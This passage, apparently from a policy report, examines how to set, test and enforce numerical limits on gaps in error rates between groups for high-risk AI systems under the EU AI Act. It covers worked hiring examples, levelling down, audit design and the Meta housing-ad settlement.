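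It is therefore hard to predict how a court would treat the hiring software, which recommends 50% of men and 36% of women. The gap of 14 points is larger than the 8.5 points in *Seymour-Smith*, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.72, is further from equality. But the software is only 1.28 times as likely to turn away women as men, while the British rule was 1.38 times as likely to exclude women. The employer would probably have to justify the software.

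These cases compare how many people in each group a rule excludes, which is closer to comparing selection rates than error rates. A provider could equalize true positive rates and still leave a gap in selection rates that a court might ask the employer to explain. Evidence that the software treated qualified men and women alike would help justify the gap, but it would not necessarily prevent the claim.

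### Whether providers should set their own limits

The best argument for leaving the limit to providers is that high-risk systems are too varied to share one. A limit of 5 percentage points might suit hiring software, but it would have no effect on live face recognition, where false positive rates are a tiny fraction of a percent. The error that matters also varies. In hiring, it is overlooking a good candidate, who loses a chance at a job. In welfare, it is wrongly flagging an applicant, who may then face a home visit. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard could be too prescriptive for such different systems, but also that it could be too vague to help anyone.

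Providers also know which outcomes they can observe and how much data they have for each group, and they may know how much accuracy they would lose by closing a gap. Because the main fairness criteria usually conflict when base rates differ, a law with tight limits on several of them could exclude every workable system. Idaho's first bill might have done this for pretrial risk tools. A provider can instead choose the criterion that addresses the worst harm in its own setting. It can also lower its limit as its model improves without waiting for the committee, which has missed two deadlines.

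The argument from context is a strong one for setting different limits for different uses, but it doesn't explain why two products that screen applicants for the same jobs should have different limits. The argument from expertise is also incomplete, because the employer or police force often chooses the cutoff, and the provider may never see the people its product is used on. With the British police software, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people was zero at one cutoff and 39 percentage points at another. A provider's limit therefore means little unless the provider also specifies the conditions under which it holds.

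Providers also have a conflict of interest. Article 9 requires them to define thresholds before testing but does not stop them from running a private trial first. A provider that found an 8-point gap could set its limit at 10 points and pass its official test. Even honest providers could mislead buyers with their results. Suppose one hiring product has a gap of 9 points and a limit of 10, and another has a gap of 6 points and a limit of 5. The first passes and the second fails, although the second treats qualified women and men more equally. A buyer who sees only whether each product passed would choose the one with the larger gap, and the stricter provider would have a reason to relax its limit.

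Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma for standards bodies. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle disputed questions about bias themselves, but if they seek consensus among groups with opposing interests, they may never reach it. A standard that lets each provider choose the limit avoids this dilemma, but it leaves the decision to companies, which have even less claim to make it on the public's behalf.

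Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the standards bodies publish neither minutes nor a list of participants and bind participants to confidentiality. In *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission cites a code of conduct that makes transparency a principle of the process. Drafts were still confidential in February 2026, according to ETUC.

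After a complaint from a non-governmental organization, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence. At the time, the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The decision came on November 25, 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration by the Commission, which reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups. The Ombudsman still suggested ways to make the process more open. The Commission's review protects against a weak standard, but much less against a weak limit that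 a provider sets later under an approved standard.

The law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky argue more broadly that regulators demand fairness from AI without saying which kind they want. The AI Act is open to this criticism. A provider that equalizes true positive rates may still have unequal selection rates, and an authority or a court can fault it for whichever gap remains. Letting providers choose their own limits also leaves them with the legal risk of having chosen wrongly.

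The bias standard could reduce these problems without setting a limit for every use. For example, it could require all providers of hiring software to report true and false positive rates for the same groups, at the cutoffs their customers use and with confidence bounds. Providers would still set their own limits, but buyers could compare products, and a regulator that later wanted to set a common limit would know what gaps existing systems have.

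## How large a gap to allow

The EU AI Act leaves each provider to choose the largest gap it will accept. A regulator that wants a common limit also has to choose a number. It can base that number on an existing convention, the harm a gap does, the gap the best systems achieve, or the smallest gap a test can detect. These methods can give very different limits for the same system.

For example, an employer might use a test to score applicants from two groups, A and B, and accept everyone who scores above 1. Unqualified applicants' scores average 0 in both groups. Qualified applicants' scores average 2 in group A but only 1.5 in group B, so the test is worse at recognising qualified people in group B. If each of these sets of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the employer accepts 84% of qualified applicants in group A and 69% in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points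 in true positive rates. The false positive rate is 16% in both groups.

### Borrowing a convention

Software for measuring bias often comes with default limits. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation for one package, gives a "fair area" of -0.1 to 0.1 for the difference between true positive rates and 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio of selection rates. *fairness_check*, a function in the fairmodels package, applies a minimum ratio of 0.8 to true positive rates and several other measures. The hiring test, with true positive rates of 69% and 84%, fails the limit on the difference, which is 0.15, but passes the limit on the ratio, which is 0.82.

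The 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, which concerns selection rates, not true positive rates. In R-bloggers' *What is new in fairmodels?*, the developer says he looked for a European equivalent and asked lawyers, but found none and settled on 80% as "a good tangible boundary". The package's changelog, published by ModelOriented, shows that it switched from differences to ratios at the same time. Some researchers also follow precedent. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five teams why they had measured gaps as differences, and all five had done so simply because earlier papers had.

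The choice between a ratio and a difference matters because a minimum ratio also limits the difference, while a limit on the difference doesn't limit the ratio. The shortfall of a ratio from 1 equals the difference divided by the higher rate, and no rate exceeds 1, so a minimum ratio of 0.8 keeps the difference within 20 percentage points. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. With Holistic AI's range of 0.8 to 1.2, the result can depend on which group's rate is the denominator. An employer that selects 50% of men and 41% of women passes if it divides the women's rate by the men's (0.82) but fails if it divides the men's rate by the women's (1.22). The range in *fairness_check*, 0.8 to 1.25, avoids this because 1.25 is 1/0.8.

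A convention is quick to apply, and a provider can't tailor it to its own product. But a default of 0.1 allows the same gap for missed cancers as for extra passport checks. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, another widely used package, warns that the four-fifths rule "has no validity" outside US federal employment law. Researchers generally expect someone else to set the number, so a regulator that adopted a software default could not treat it as their judgement of what gap is acceptable. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) calls the tolerance "application- and policy-dependent", and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, treat it as an input that an outside regulator may set.

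### Limiting harm

A gap in percentage points can be restated as a number of people wrongly refused. If 10,000 people in the worse-served group merit a positive decision, a gap of 3 points means that 300 more of them are refused than would be at the other group's rate. With the hiring test's gap of 15 points, 1,500 more are refused.

The number of extra refusals a regulator can tolerate depends on what happens to people after they are refused. Suppose it decides that the gap should permanently deprive no more than 60 of the 10,000 people of a benefit they deserve. If appeals correct 80% of wrong refusals, it can allow 300 extra refusals, or a gap of 3 points. If nobody can appeal, it can allow only 60, or 0.6 points. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, also want limits based on harm, and note that harm varies even between uses of the same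 technology. When police use face recognition to scan a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. When officials use it to check that migrants are complying with visa conditions, a failure to recognise someone can lead to deportation.

This method gives a reason for the number, but somebody still has to set the cutoff at 60 people rather than 61, and data on what happens to people after a refusal are often poor. The final limit also has to be a rate, because a flat allowance of 300 extra refusals would be 3 percentage points in a group of 10,000 and 30 percentage points in a group of 1,000. Each member of the smaller group would then face ten times the extra risk.

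### Matching the best achievable system

The FDA based its oximeter limits on what existing technology could do, and a regulator of hiring tests could do the same. Suppose a rival test gives qualified applicants in group B an average score of 1.8 and is otherwise identical. At a cutoff of 1, it accepts 79% of them, so its gap is about 5 points, and its false positive rate is still 16%. The first employer would then struggle to defend its 15-point gap.

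The comparison has to include accuracy, since a rival model could have a smaller gap only because it serves group A badly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which another algorithm would be more accurate than the current one without a larger gap in selection rates, and shows how to build that algorithm without using group membership as an input. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) describes software that considers only models in which no group's performance can improve without another's getting worse, and picks the one that scores best on a chosen fairness measure.

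Providers can hardly call a limit impossible if the best existing system already meets it. But that system may still have a large gap, and an industry that has always collected poor data on one group would get a loose limit. The limit also needs regular revision, and a company that expects its improvements to become compulsory for everyone, itself included, may be reluctant to reveal them.

### Matching what a test can detect

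A tolerance is hard to enforce if it is much smaller than the gap a test can detect. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and the provider must show with 95% confidence that group B's rate is not below group A's by more than the tolerance. With 100 qualified people from each group, the provider has an 80% chance of succeeding only if the tolerance is at least 14 points. For the same chance of success, the provider needs about 800 qualified people per group if the tolerance is 5 points, and about 2,200 if it is 3 points.

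Many statistical methods for fairness audits test whether the gap is exactly zero, which a large enough sample will nearly always disprove. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether the gap exceeds a preset tolerance in the harmful direction. It makes more sense to base that tolerance on harm, and then require a sample large enough to test it, than to base it on what the test can detect. Otherwise, the smallest groups would get the loosest limits, and a provider could loosen its own limit by testing fewer people. If no current system can comply, the smallest achievable gap is a reasonable interim limit.

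### Meeting the limit by making people worse off

Suppose the regulator sets a tolerance of 5 points for the hiring test. The employer can comply in at least four ways without improving the test.

| | Cutoff, A | Cutoff, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
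| Lower B's cutoff | 1 | 0.69 | 84.1% | 79.1% | 15.9% | 24.5% |
| Raise A's cutoff | 1.35 | 1 | 74.1% | 69.1% | 8.8% | 15.9% |
| Lower the shared cutoff | 0.08 | 0.08 | 97.3% | 92.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Raise the shared cutoff | 3.42 | 3.42 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Lowering group B's cutoff helps qualified people in group B, but it also lets in more unqualified ones. Closing the gap completely this way would raise group B's false positive rate to 31%. Raising group A's cutoff also narrows the gap, but it helps no applicant in either group.

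US law bans separate cutoffs by race or sex in hiring tests, so the employer must either accept nearly half of all unqualified applicants or turn away almost everyone. A modest increase in the shared cutoff would widen the gap, which grows to nearly 20 points at a cutoff of 1.75 before it starts to shrink. Raising a shared cutoff can also replace one gap with another, as it did with the British police software. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), the gap in false positive rates fell close to zero while the gap in false negative rates approached 100 points.

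Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" to mean reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Their main example is a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among Black patients than among White ones. Its developers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients for follow-up, until the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some White patients as low risk, which leaves more White patients undiagnosed and does nothing for Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this to Jackson, Mississippi, which responded to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools to everyone, a closure the Supreme Court let stand in 1971.

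Developers can level down without intending to, because fairness software typically looks for the most accurate model that meets the limit. Changing the decisions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions, so the software tends to change some in each. In the hiring example, suppose both groups are the same size, half of each is qualified, and the rule demands exactly equal true positive rates. The most accurate pair of cutoffs gives both groups a rate of 81%. Keeping group A at 84% and raising group B to match would accept 310 more of every 10,000 qualified people in each group. The software would reject that option because it gets 67 fewer of every 40,000 decisions right.

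*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a lending model that predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. A standard tool for equalizing these rates (selection-rate parity) brought the ratio to 0.97. It did so by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, twice the actual default rate. Part of the increase came from a change in the tool's objective, but an auditor who checked only the ratio would have seen a clear success.

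### A legal limit that reduced reach

Levelling down has also happened under a legally binding limit. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. The settlement limits how far the race and gender mix of an ad's views can differ from that of its eligible audience, so it concerns exposure, not error rates. For example, the difference by race must be below 10% for 81% of ads with at least 1,000 views.

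Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with and without the system that Meta built to comply. The system brought the gap from over 10% to under 10% for all 18 ads tested for race. But with it, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. For one of the ads, for a hair product, both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons by race or gender.

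The loss was avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues divided an ad's budget between groups instead, the ad reached more people in every group than it did under Meta's system, and at lower cost. The settlement's wording also allows other evasions. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced by gender. The settlement lets 19% of ads exceed the racial limit, and Meta could use this allowance to exempt the largest ones. Those ads would account for about 79% of all views if housing ads are distributed like political ads. Imana and colleagues did not show that Meta had used the allowance this way.

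### Minimums and better tests

One reply to the levelling-down objection is to set a minimum level of performance alongside the gap limit. If half of each group is qualified, an accuracy minimum of 75% would rule out both of the shared cutoffs that comply with the 5-point limit, since they classify only 74% and 53% of applicants correctly. The employer could still raise group A's cutoff, which leaves accuracy almost unchanged at about 80%. A minimum true positive rate of 79% in every group would prevent that too.

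Mittelstadt and colleagues would go further and replace the gap limit with a minimum for every group, so that a provider gains nothing by treating anyone worse. A minimum is also much easier to meet with a shared cutoff. The employer could reach 79% in group B by lowering the cutoff for everyone to 0.69, which would accept about a quarter of unqualified applicants instead of nearly half. But group A's rate would rise to 90%, leaving a gap of 11 points. A minimum true positive rate also needs a cap on false positives, or the employer could comply by accepting everyone.

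The right minimum depends on the system. In ad delivery, it could be a floor on total exposure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to treat men and women equally. In one scenario, the platform complied by serving men worse without serving women any better. Requiring total ad views to stay constant prevented this.

The other reply is to require better data and better models. If the employer in the example improved its test until qualified people in group B averaged 1.81 instead of 1.5, the gap would fall to 5 points at the original cutoff, with no extra false positives. A strict combination of limits can make a better test the only way to comply. For example, no pair of cutoffs lets the original test meet a gap limit of 5 points, a minimum true positive rate of 79% and a maximum false positive rate of 20% in each group. But Mittelstadt and colleagues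 concede that improvement can be slow and expensive and isn't always possible. If no available test complies, the employer may use unstructured interviews instead, which could be less fair, so a regulator should consider what would replace the test before ruling it out.

A lower rate for the better-served group is not always levelling down, because the other group may gain. Suppose the employer fills the same fixed number of jobs as it did with the original test. Equalizing true positive rates then gives both groups a rate of 76.5%. Group A loses about 760 of every 10,000 qualified people it would have placed and group B gains about 740, so most of the jobs group A loses go to group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that reducing one group's advantage can be justified when the benefit is scarce and another group gains. This defence does not apply to cancer diagnosis, because a correct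 diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.

### What a tighter limit costs

The accuracy lost by tightening a limit depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows what happens in group B if the employer moves only that group's cutoff.

| Gap allowed (points) | False positive rate, B | Accuracy in B if half are qualified | Accuracy in B if a fifth are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (original test) | 15.9% | 76.6% | 81.1% |
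| 10 | 19.7% | 77.2% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| 0 | 30.9% | 76.6% | 72.1% |

If half of the group is qualified, a limit of 5 points slightly improves accuracy, because the original cutoff was too strict for group B. If only a fifth is qualified, each further tightening lowers accuracy, first by about 2 points, then by another 3, then by another 4. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of any general claim about how much a fairness limit reduces accuracy, including the claim that it doesn't.

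Earlier proofs show that separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to equalize true positive rates, and *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) extends such results to rules that require only partial equality. Banning separate cutoffs therefore lowers the accuracy achievable at any given tolerance. Suppose the employer in the example wants to meet the 5-point limit and still accept at least 84% of qualified applicants in group A. It has to accept 24.5% of unqualified applicants in group B if it uses separate cutoffs, but 47% of unqualified applicants in both groups if it uses a shared cutoff.

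Results on real data vary just as much. Narla applied the same tool to data from criminal justice, lending, education and other fields. On law school data, the tool cut the gap in selection rates by 96% to 97% for three models. One model lost 1 point of accuracy, and the other two lost about 15 and 16. Where the gap was already tiny, the tool often made it worse. In one set of loans to farm businesses, it raised the selection-rate gap between types of business from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A rule that allowed a gap of 1 point would not have required any change to that model.

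Requiring equalized odds can reduce accuracy especially sharply. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, imposed it on models trained on US census data, using separate cutoffs. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome being predicted, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points, respectively. As with Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender, the group that is hardest to classify limits accuracy for the others. When the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within a point of the original only 1.7% of the time.

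The effect of a tolerance also depends on whether it limits the average gap or every gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) studies numerical predictions, such as income, and limits the distance between groups' predictions rather than their error rates. Suppose predicted incomes in two groups differ by $4,000 in the lower half of each group and by $12,000 in the upper half. If the average gap may be at most $5,000, the most accurate correction takes $3,000 off both gaps, leaving $1,000 in the lower half and $9,000 in the upper half. If no gap may exceed $5,000, the most accurate correction leaves the $4,000 gap alone and cuts the $12,000 gap to $5,000.

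### Small and overlapping groups

A system can have no gap between men and women, or between Black and White people, and still have one between combinations of sex and race. Suppose a system accepts 90% of qualified White men and Black women but only 70% of qualified Black men and White women, with equal numbers of qualified people in each of the four groups. It accepts 80% of qualified people of each sex and each race, so both gaps are zero, but the rates for the four groups differ by as much as 20 points.

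Testing every combination of characteristics also increases the gaps that arise by chance. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If a test includes 10,000 qualified people spread evenly across them, each combination has 250. If the true positive rate is exactly 80% in all 40, chance will still typically produce a gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. With the same 10,000 people divided into two equal groups, the typical chance gap is about 0.6 points. A 5-point tolerance on the measured gap would therefore work well for the two-group test, but a perfectly equal system would almost always exceed it when tested on all 40 combinations.

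Real groups are rarely the same size, which makes the measured gap even less reliable. In Narla's test on the COMPAS data, one model appeared to have an equalized odds gap of 100 points. The test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and without such tiny groups the gap was about 30 points. Leaving out every group with fewer than 30 people makes the figure more stable, but the rule then no longer protects those groups.

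Significance tests also need adjusting when there are many comparisons. If each of 40 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A common correction divides the 5% among all the comparisons, but this makes each confidence interval about 65% wider, so real problems in small groups are harder to prove.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If a group's true positive rate is 12 points below everyone else's, with confidence bounds of 4 and 20, the measure counts 4 points. If the bounds are −3 and 27, it counts nothing. This avoids penalizing noise while still distinguishing large problems from small ones. But the proposal averages the result over all groups, so if one group among 40 has an excess of 10 points, it adds only a quarter of a point to the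 average. A regulator would do better to look at each group's figure separately. A zero in a small group may mean only that the sample was too small, so the regulator should also treat it as a reason to collect more data, for example by combining several years of results.

A penalty tied to the worst-served group would be unreliable for the same reason. Tomar compared runs of the same audit that differed only in the random seed and the sample it produced, and found that the worst-served combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time.

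## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

A limit on the gap is hardest to enforce when the measured gap is close to it. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points in true positive rates. A hiring tool accepts 85% of 500 qualified people in one group and 79% of 500 qualified people in another. The measured gap is 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Neither the regulator nor the firm can prove from this sample whether the true gap exceeds 5 points.

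### Who loses when the test is inconclusive

With 500 people per group, the regulator could prove a breach only if the measured gap reached about 10 points, and the firm could prove compliance only if the gap was about half a point or less. For any measured gap in between, the firm keeps selling the tool if the regulator has to prove a breach, but fails if it has to prove compliance itself.

The table shows each side's chance of proving its case, if the true positive rate in the better-served group is 85%.

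| True gap (points) | Firm proves compliance, 500 per group | Regulator proves breach, 500 per group | Firm proves compliance, 5,000 per group | Regulator proves breach, 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 2.5 | 19% | 0.1% | 92% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 7.5 | 0.1% | 17% | almost 0% | 90% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 51% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

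With the smaller sample, if the firm must prove compliance, a tool with no gap between groups would fail 40% of the time. If the regulator must prove a breach, a 10-point gap, twice the tolerance, would go undetected about half the time. Firms also have a reason to test more people when they must prove compliance, and as few as they can when every inconclusive case is decided in their favor.

That is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the firm, which usually holds the records and can add to them more cheaply than a regulator can. The FDA's draft guidance for oximeters puts the burden there. The argument is weaker for a small firm with few customers in one group, which might never gather enough data to prove that its product is fair, even if it is.

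More data would not settle every case. If the true gap were 7.5 points, the regulator would need about 3,800 qualified people per group for an 80% chance of proving a breach. For a gap of 6 points, it would need about 23,000. Leaving the closest cases unresolved does limited harm, because a gap 1 point over the limit means 10 extra wrong refusals per 1,000 qualified people.

A rule can also shift the burden of proof partway through a case. For example, a measured gap above 5 points could oblige the firm to run a larger test and prove compliance. Similarly, under American disparate-impact law, once a worker shows a disparity, the employer must justify the practice. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports a worry that AI makes this justification too easy, because developers build a model to predict something the employer legitimately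 wants. A tolerance avoids that problem if the firm must prove the size of the gap rather than the usefulness of the tool.

### Certifying a violation and screening for one

In October 2026, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* proposed separate tests for certification and screening. Certification supports a formal finding that a gap exceeds the tolerance, so it has to keep false accusations rare. Screening gives an early warning, so it accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

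The certification test finds a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the gap is above the tolerance. In large samples, it flags a compliant provider at most 5% of the time, and far less often when the true gap is well below the tolerance. The hiring tool's lower bound is about 1 point, so the test would confirm that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the tolerance.

The proposal's most sensitive screening test raises an alert when the measured gap exceeds the tolerance by so much that chance alone would produce such an excess only 8% of the time. For the hiring tool, the measured gap would have to be about 8.5 points, so even this test would usually not raise an alert at 6 points.

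The researchers simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people in each. Outcomes were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the gaps and the tolerance of 0.25 are in standard deviations, not percentage points.

| Simulated audit | Certification | Most sensitive screening |
|---|---|---|
| No gap in any group: chance of at least one false flag | 0% | 30% |
| Every gap exactly at the tolerance: chance of at least one false flag | 5% | 90% |
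| Half the groups 0.25 over the tolerance: share of violations caught | 19% | 58% |
| Half the groups 0.25 over the tolerance: average share of flags that were false | 4% | 16% |
| Every group 0.5 over the tolerance: share of violations caught | 91% | 95% |

Screening detects three times as many moderate violations, which makes it useful for deciding where to collect more data. It would be a very poor basis for fines, because it almost always flags a violation even when every group is exactly at the limit.

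The distinction is more useful than this particular screening test. Part of the test compares two random halves of the same group, and that part triggers 5% of the time regardless of the gap between groups. In large samples, this brings the test's false alarm rate to 12.6% when the true gap equals the tolerance. By the proposal's formulas, a certification test loosened to the same false alarm rate would catch 80% of gaps that exceed the tolerance by two standard errors, while the screening test would catch 74%.

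*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* also applies the certification test to the Broward County data on COMPAS, using precision instead of true positive rates. The higher-risk label was correct about 4 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for White ones. The test certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. But it treats the precision for White defendants as exact, even though that figure comes from only 854 people. Allowing for chance in both groups reduces the 95% lower bound on the gap from about 2.1 points to 0.6, so the test no longer certifies a violation at the 1-point tolerance.

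The proposal covers only cases in which the regulator has to prove a breach. Its researchers say it is still hard to construct a powerful screening test for cases in which the firm has to prove compliance.

### Passing the test without being fair

A firm can pass the test by choosing whose records to include. Suppose a tool has accepted 850 of 1,000 qualified people in one group and 700 of 1,000 in another, and the firm must submit records for 500 from each. Random samples would show a gap of about 15 points. If the firm instead picks 410 accepted and 90 rejected people from the second group, the gap shrinks to about 3 points. Every record is genuine, so an auditor checking each one would find nothing wrong. Having the auditor draw the sample prevents this.

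A firm can also pass by testing many models and submitting the one with the smallest measured gap. Suppose it builds 20 models, each with a true gap of 8 points, and tests each on a fresh sample of 500 qualified people per group. If the rule compares the measured gap with the 5-point tolerance, each model has an 11% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 91%. If the firm has to prove compliance with 95% confidence bounds, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 1.5%. The firm would succeed less often if the models were similar and it tested them all on the same people.

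Regulators shouldn't ban searches across many candidate models, because developers also use them to find less discriminatory models. A firm can search as widely as it likes if it then commits to one model and the auditor tests that model on people whose data wasn't used in the search.

A firm can also give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

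Very few false answers are enough. If the auditor's sample is known to the firm, the smallest number it has to change is

(true gap in the sample − tolerance) × number of qualified people in the smaller group

For the hiring tool, this is (0.06 − 0.05) × 500, or five. If the firm changes five rejections in the second group to acceptances, that group's rate rises to 80% and the gap meets the limit exactly.

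Auditors can look for such changes with "canaries", test cases whose real answers they already know, perhaps from submitting the same cases earlier as ordinary customers. If the firm changes five answers out of 1,000, and each canary has an 80% chance of looking like any other case, auditors using 50 canaries would catch the firm only 18% of the time. In biometrics, independent laboratories often run the software themselves, so a vendor can't alter individual answers, though it could submit a different version from the one it sells.

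### Hiding the sample from the provider

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published an audit design that prevents a provider from knowing which answers the auditor will check. The provider and auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which would expose any later change to them. The auditor then draws a random sample and looks up those answers using private information retrieval, a method of reading a database entry without revealing which entry it is. The auditor learns nothing about the other answers, which protects the provider's trade secrets.

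The method is practical. Looking up one answer takes about a millisecond in a small database and under four seconds in an 8-gigabyte one.

A provider that knows the sample can change exactly as many answers as it needs and be sure of passing. If it doesn't know the sample, it has to change answers throughout the candidate set, and if it only just reaches the tolerance there, it has roughly an even chance of failing. To be safer, it has to aim below the tolerance. For equal opportunity, Godinot and colleagues calculate the number of changes needed to reach a level at which passing is nearly certain:

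changes ≥ (true gap − tolerance + margin) × qualified people in the smaller group of candidates

margin = √(2 × ln(4/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of qualified people from the smaller group in the auditor's sample, and δ is the risk of failing that the provider will accept. Suppose the true gap is 10 points, the tolerance is 5, and the candidates include 50,000 qualified people from each group. The auditor samples 10,000 from each, and the provider accepts a 5% risk of failing.

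| | Provider knows the sample | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about qualified people that the provider could change | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers it changes | 500 | about 3,980 |
| Share changed | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Chance that 50 canaries expose it | 64% | 80% |

The number of changes rises eightfold, but the chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed, which rises much less. The formula also overstates how many changes a clever provider needs, because it gives a level sufficient for a near-certain pass. A more exact calculation gives about 2,900 changes and about a 70% chance of detection.

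The formula has no solution when the sample is so small that the margin is larger than the tolerance, because even removing the whole gap wouldn't meet the formula's condition. With a tolerance of 5 points, this happens when the sample has fewer than about 3,500 qualified people per group.

This weakness also affects the experiments, which covered only selection-rate parity. In seven tests using data on credit, reoffending and hate speech, a simulated provider tried to hide half its gap. Hiding the sample from the provider roughly doubled the chance of detection in most tests. For race in the COMPAS data, the chance rose from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries. But the formula's margin exceeded the tolerance in all seven tests, so the researchers assumed that a provider who couldn't see the sample would remove its whole gap, which takes twice as many changes as removing half. A provider willing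 to take more risk would change fewer answers. In the hate speech data, where one group was only 8% of the candidates, the provider was detected less than 3% of the time with 50 canaries, even when the sample was hidden.

The provider still knows the candidate set, so it could use a fairer model for those cases and its usual model for customers. Canaries are the only part of the design that can reveal this. An auditor also needs to check results after the tool is deployed, since gaps can return without any deception, as they did in Amsterdam's live pilot.

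### An enforced limit: the Meta settlement

The US government's settlement with Meta shows how a numerical limit can work with court supervision, although it limited differences in who saw housing ads rather than in error rates. The government sued in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Meta's systems for targeting and delivering the ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled.

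Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to build a system to narrow the difference between a housing ad's eligible audience and its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighted by how many ads each person saw. The actual audience is the part of that group who saw the housing ad. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience's ad views and 57% of the housing ad's views, the difference by sex is 7 percentage points. With more than two groups, the measure is the earth mover's distance, essentially the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two mixes to match.

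The original agreement contained no targets but gave the parties until December 2022 to negotiate them. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the government could return to court. After a short extension, they agreed on targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department (2023) told the court what share of ads had to be within each limit. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, along with the results for May to August 2024.

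| Largest difference allowed | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets, slightly lower, covered all ads with at least 300 views. The stages gave Meta time to improve its system while requiring progress every four months. But the targets set no maximum difference for the ads allowed to exceed the limits.

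Meta had to report every four months to an outside reviewer, whom it paid. The reviewer needed expertise in algorithmic fairness and could not have worked for either side on the case. Meta had to supply whatever information the reviewer needed, and a court could settle disputes about access. The parties chose Guidehouse, a consulting firm.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta had exceeded all eight final targets, by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the decimal, but this gives limited reassurance because Meta supplied the per-ad totals they were based on. Guidehouse tested Meta's methods on artificial data instead of checking individual users' records.

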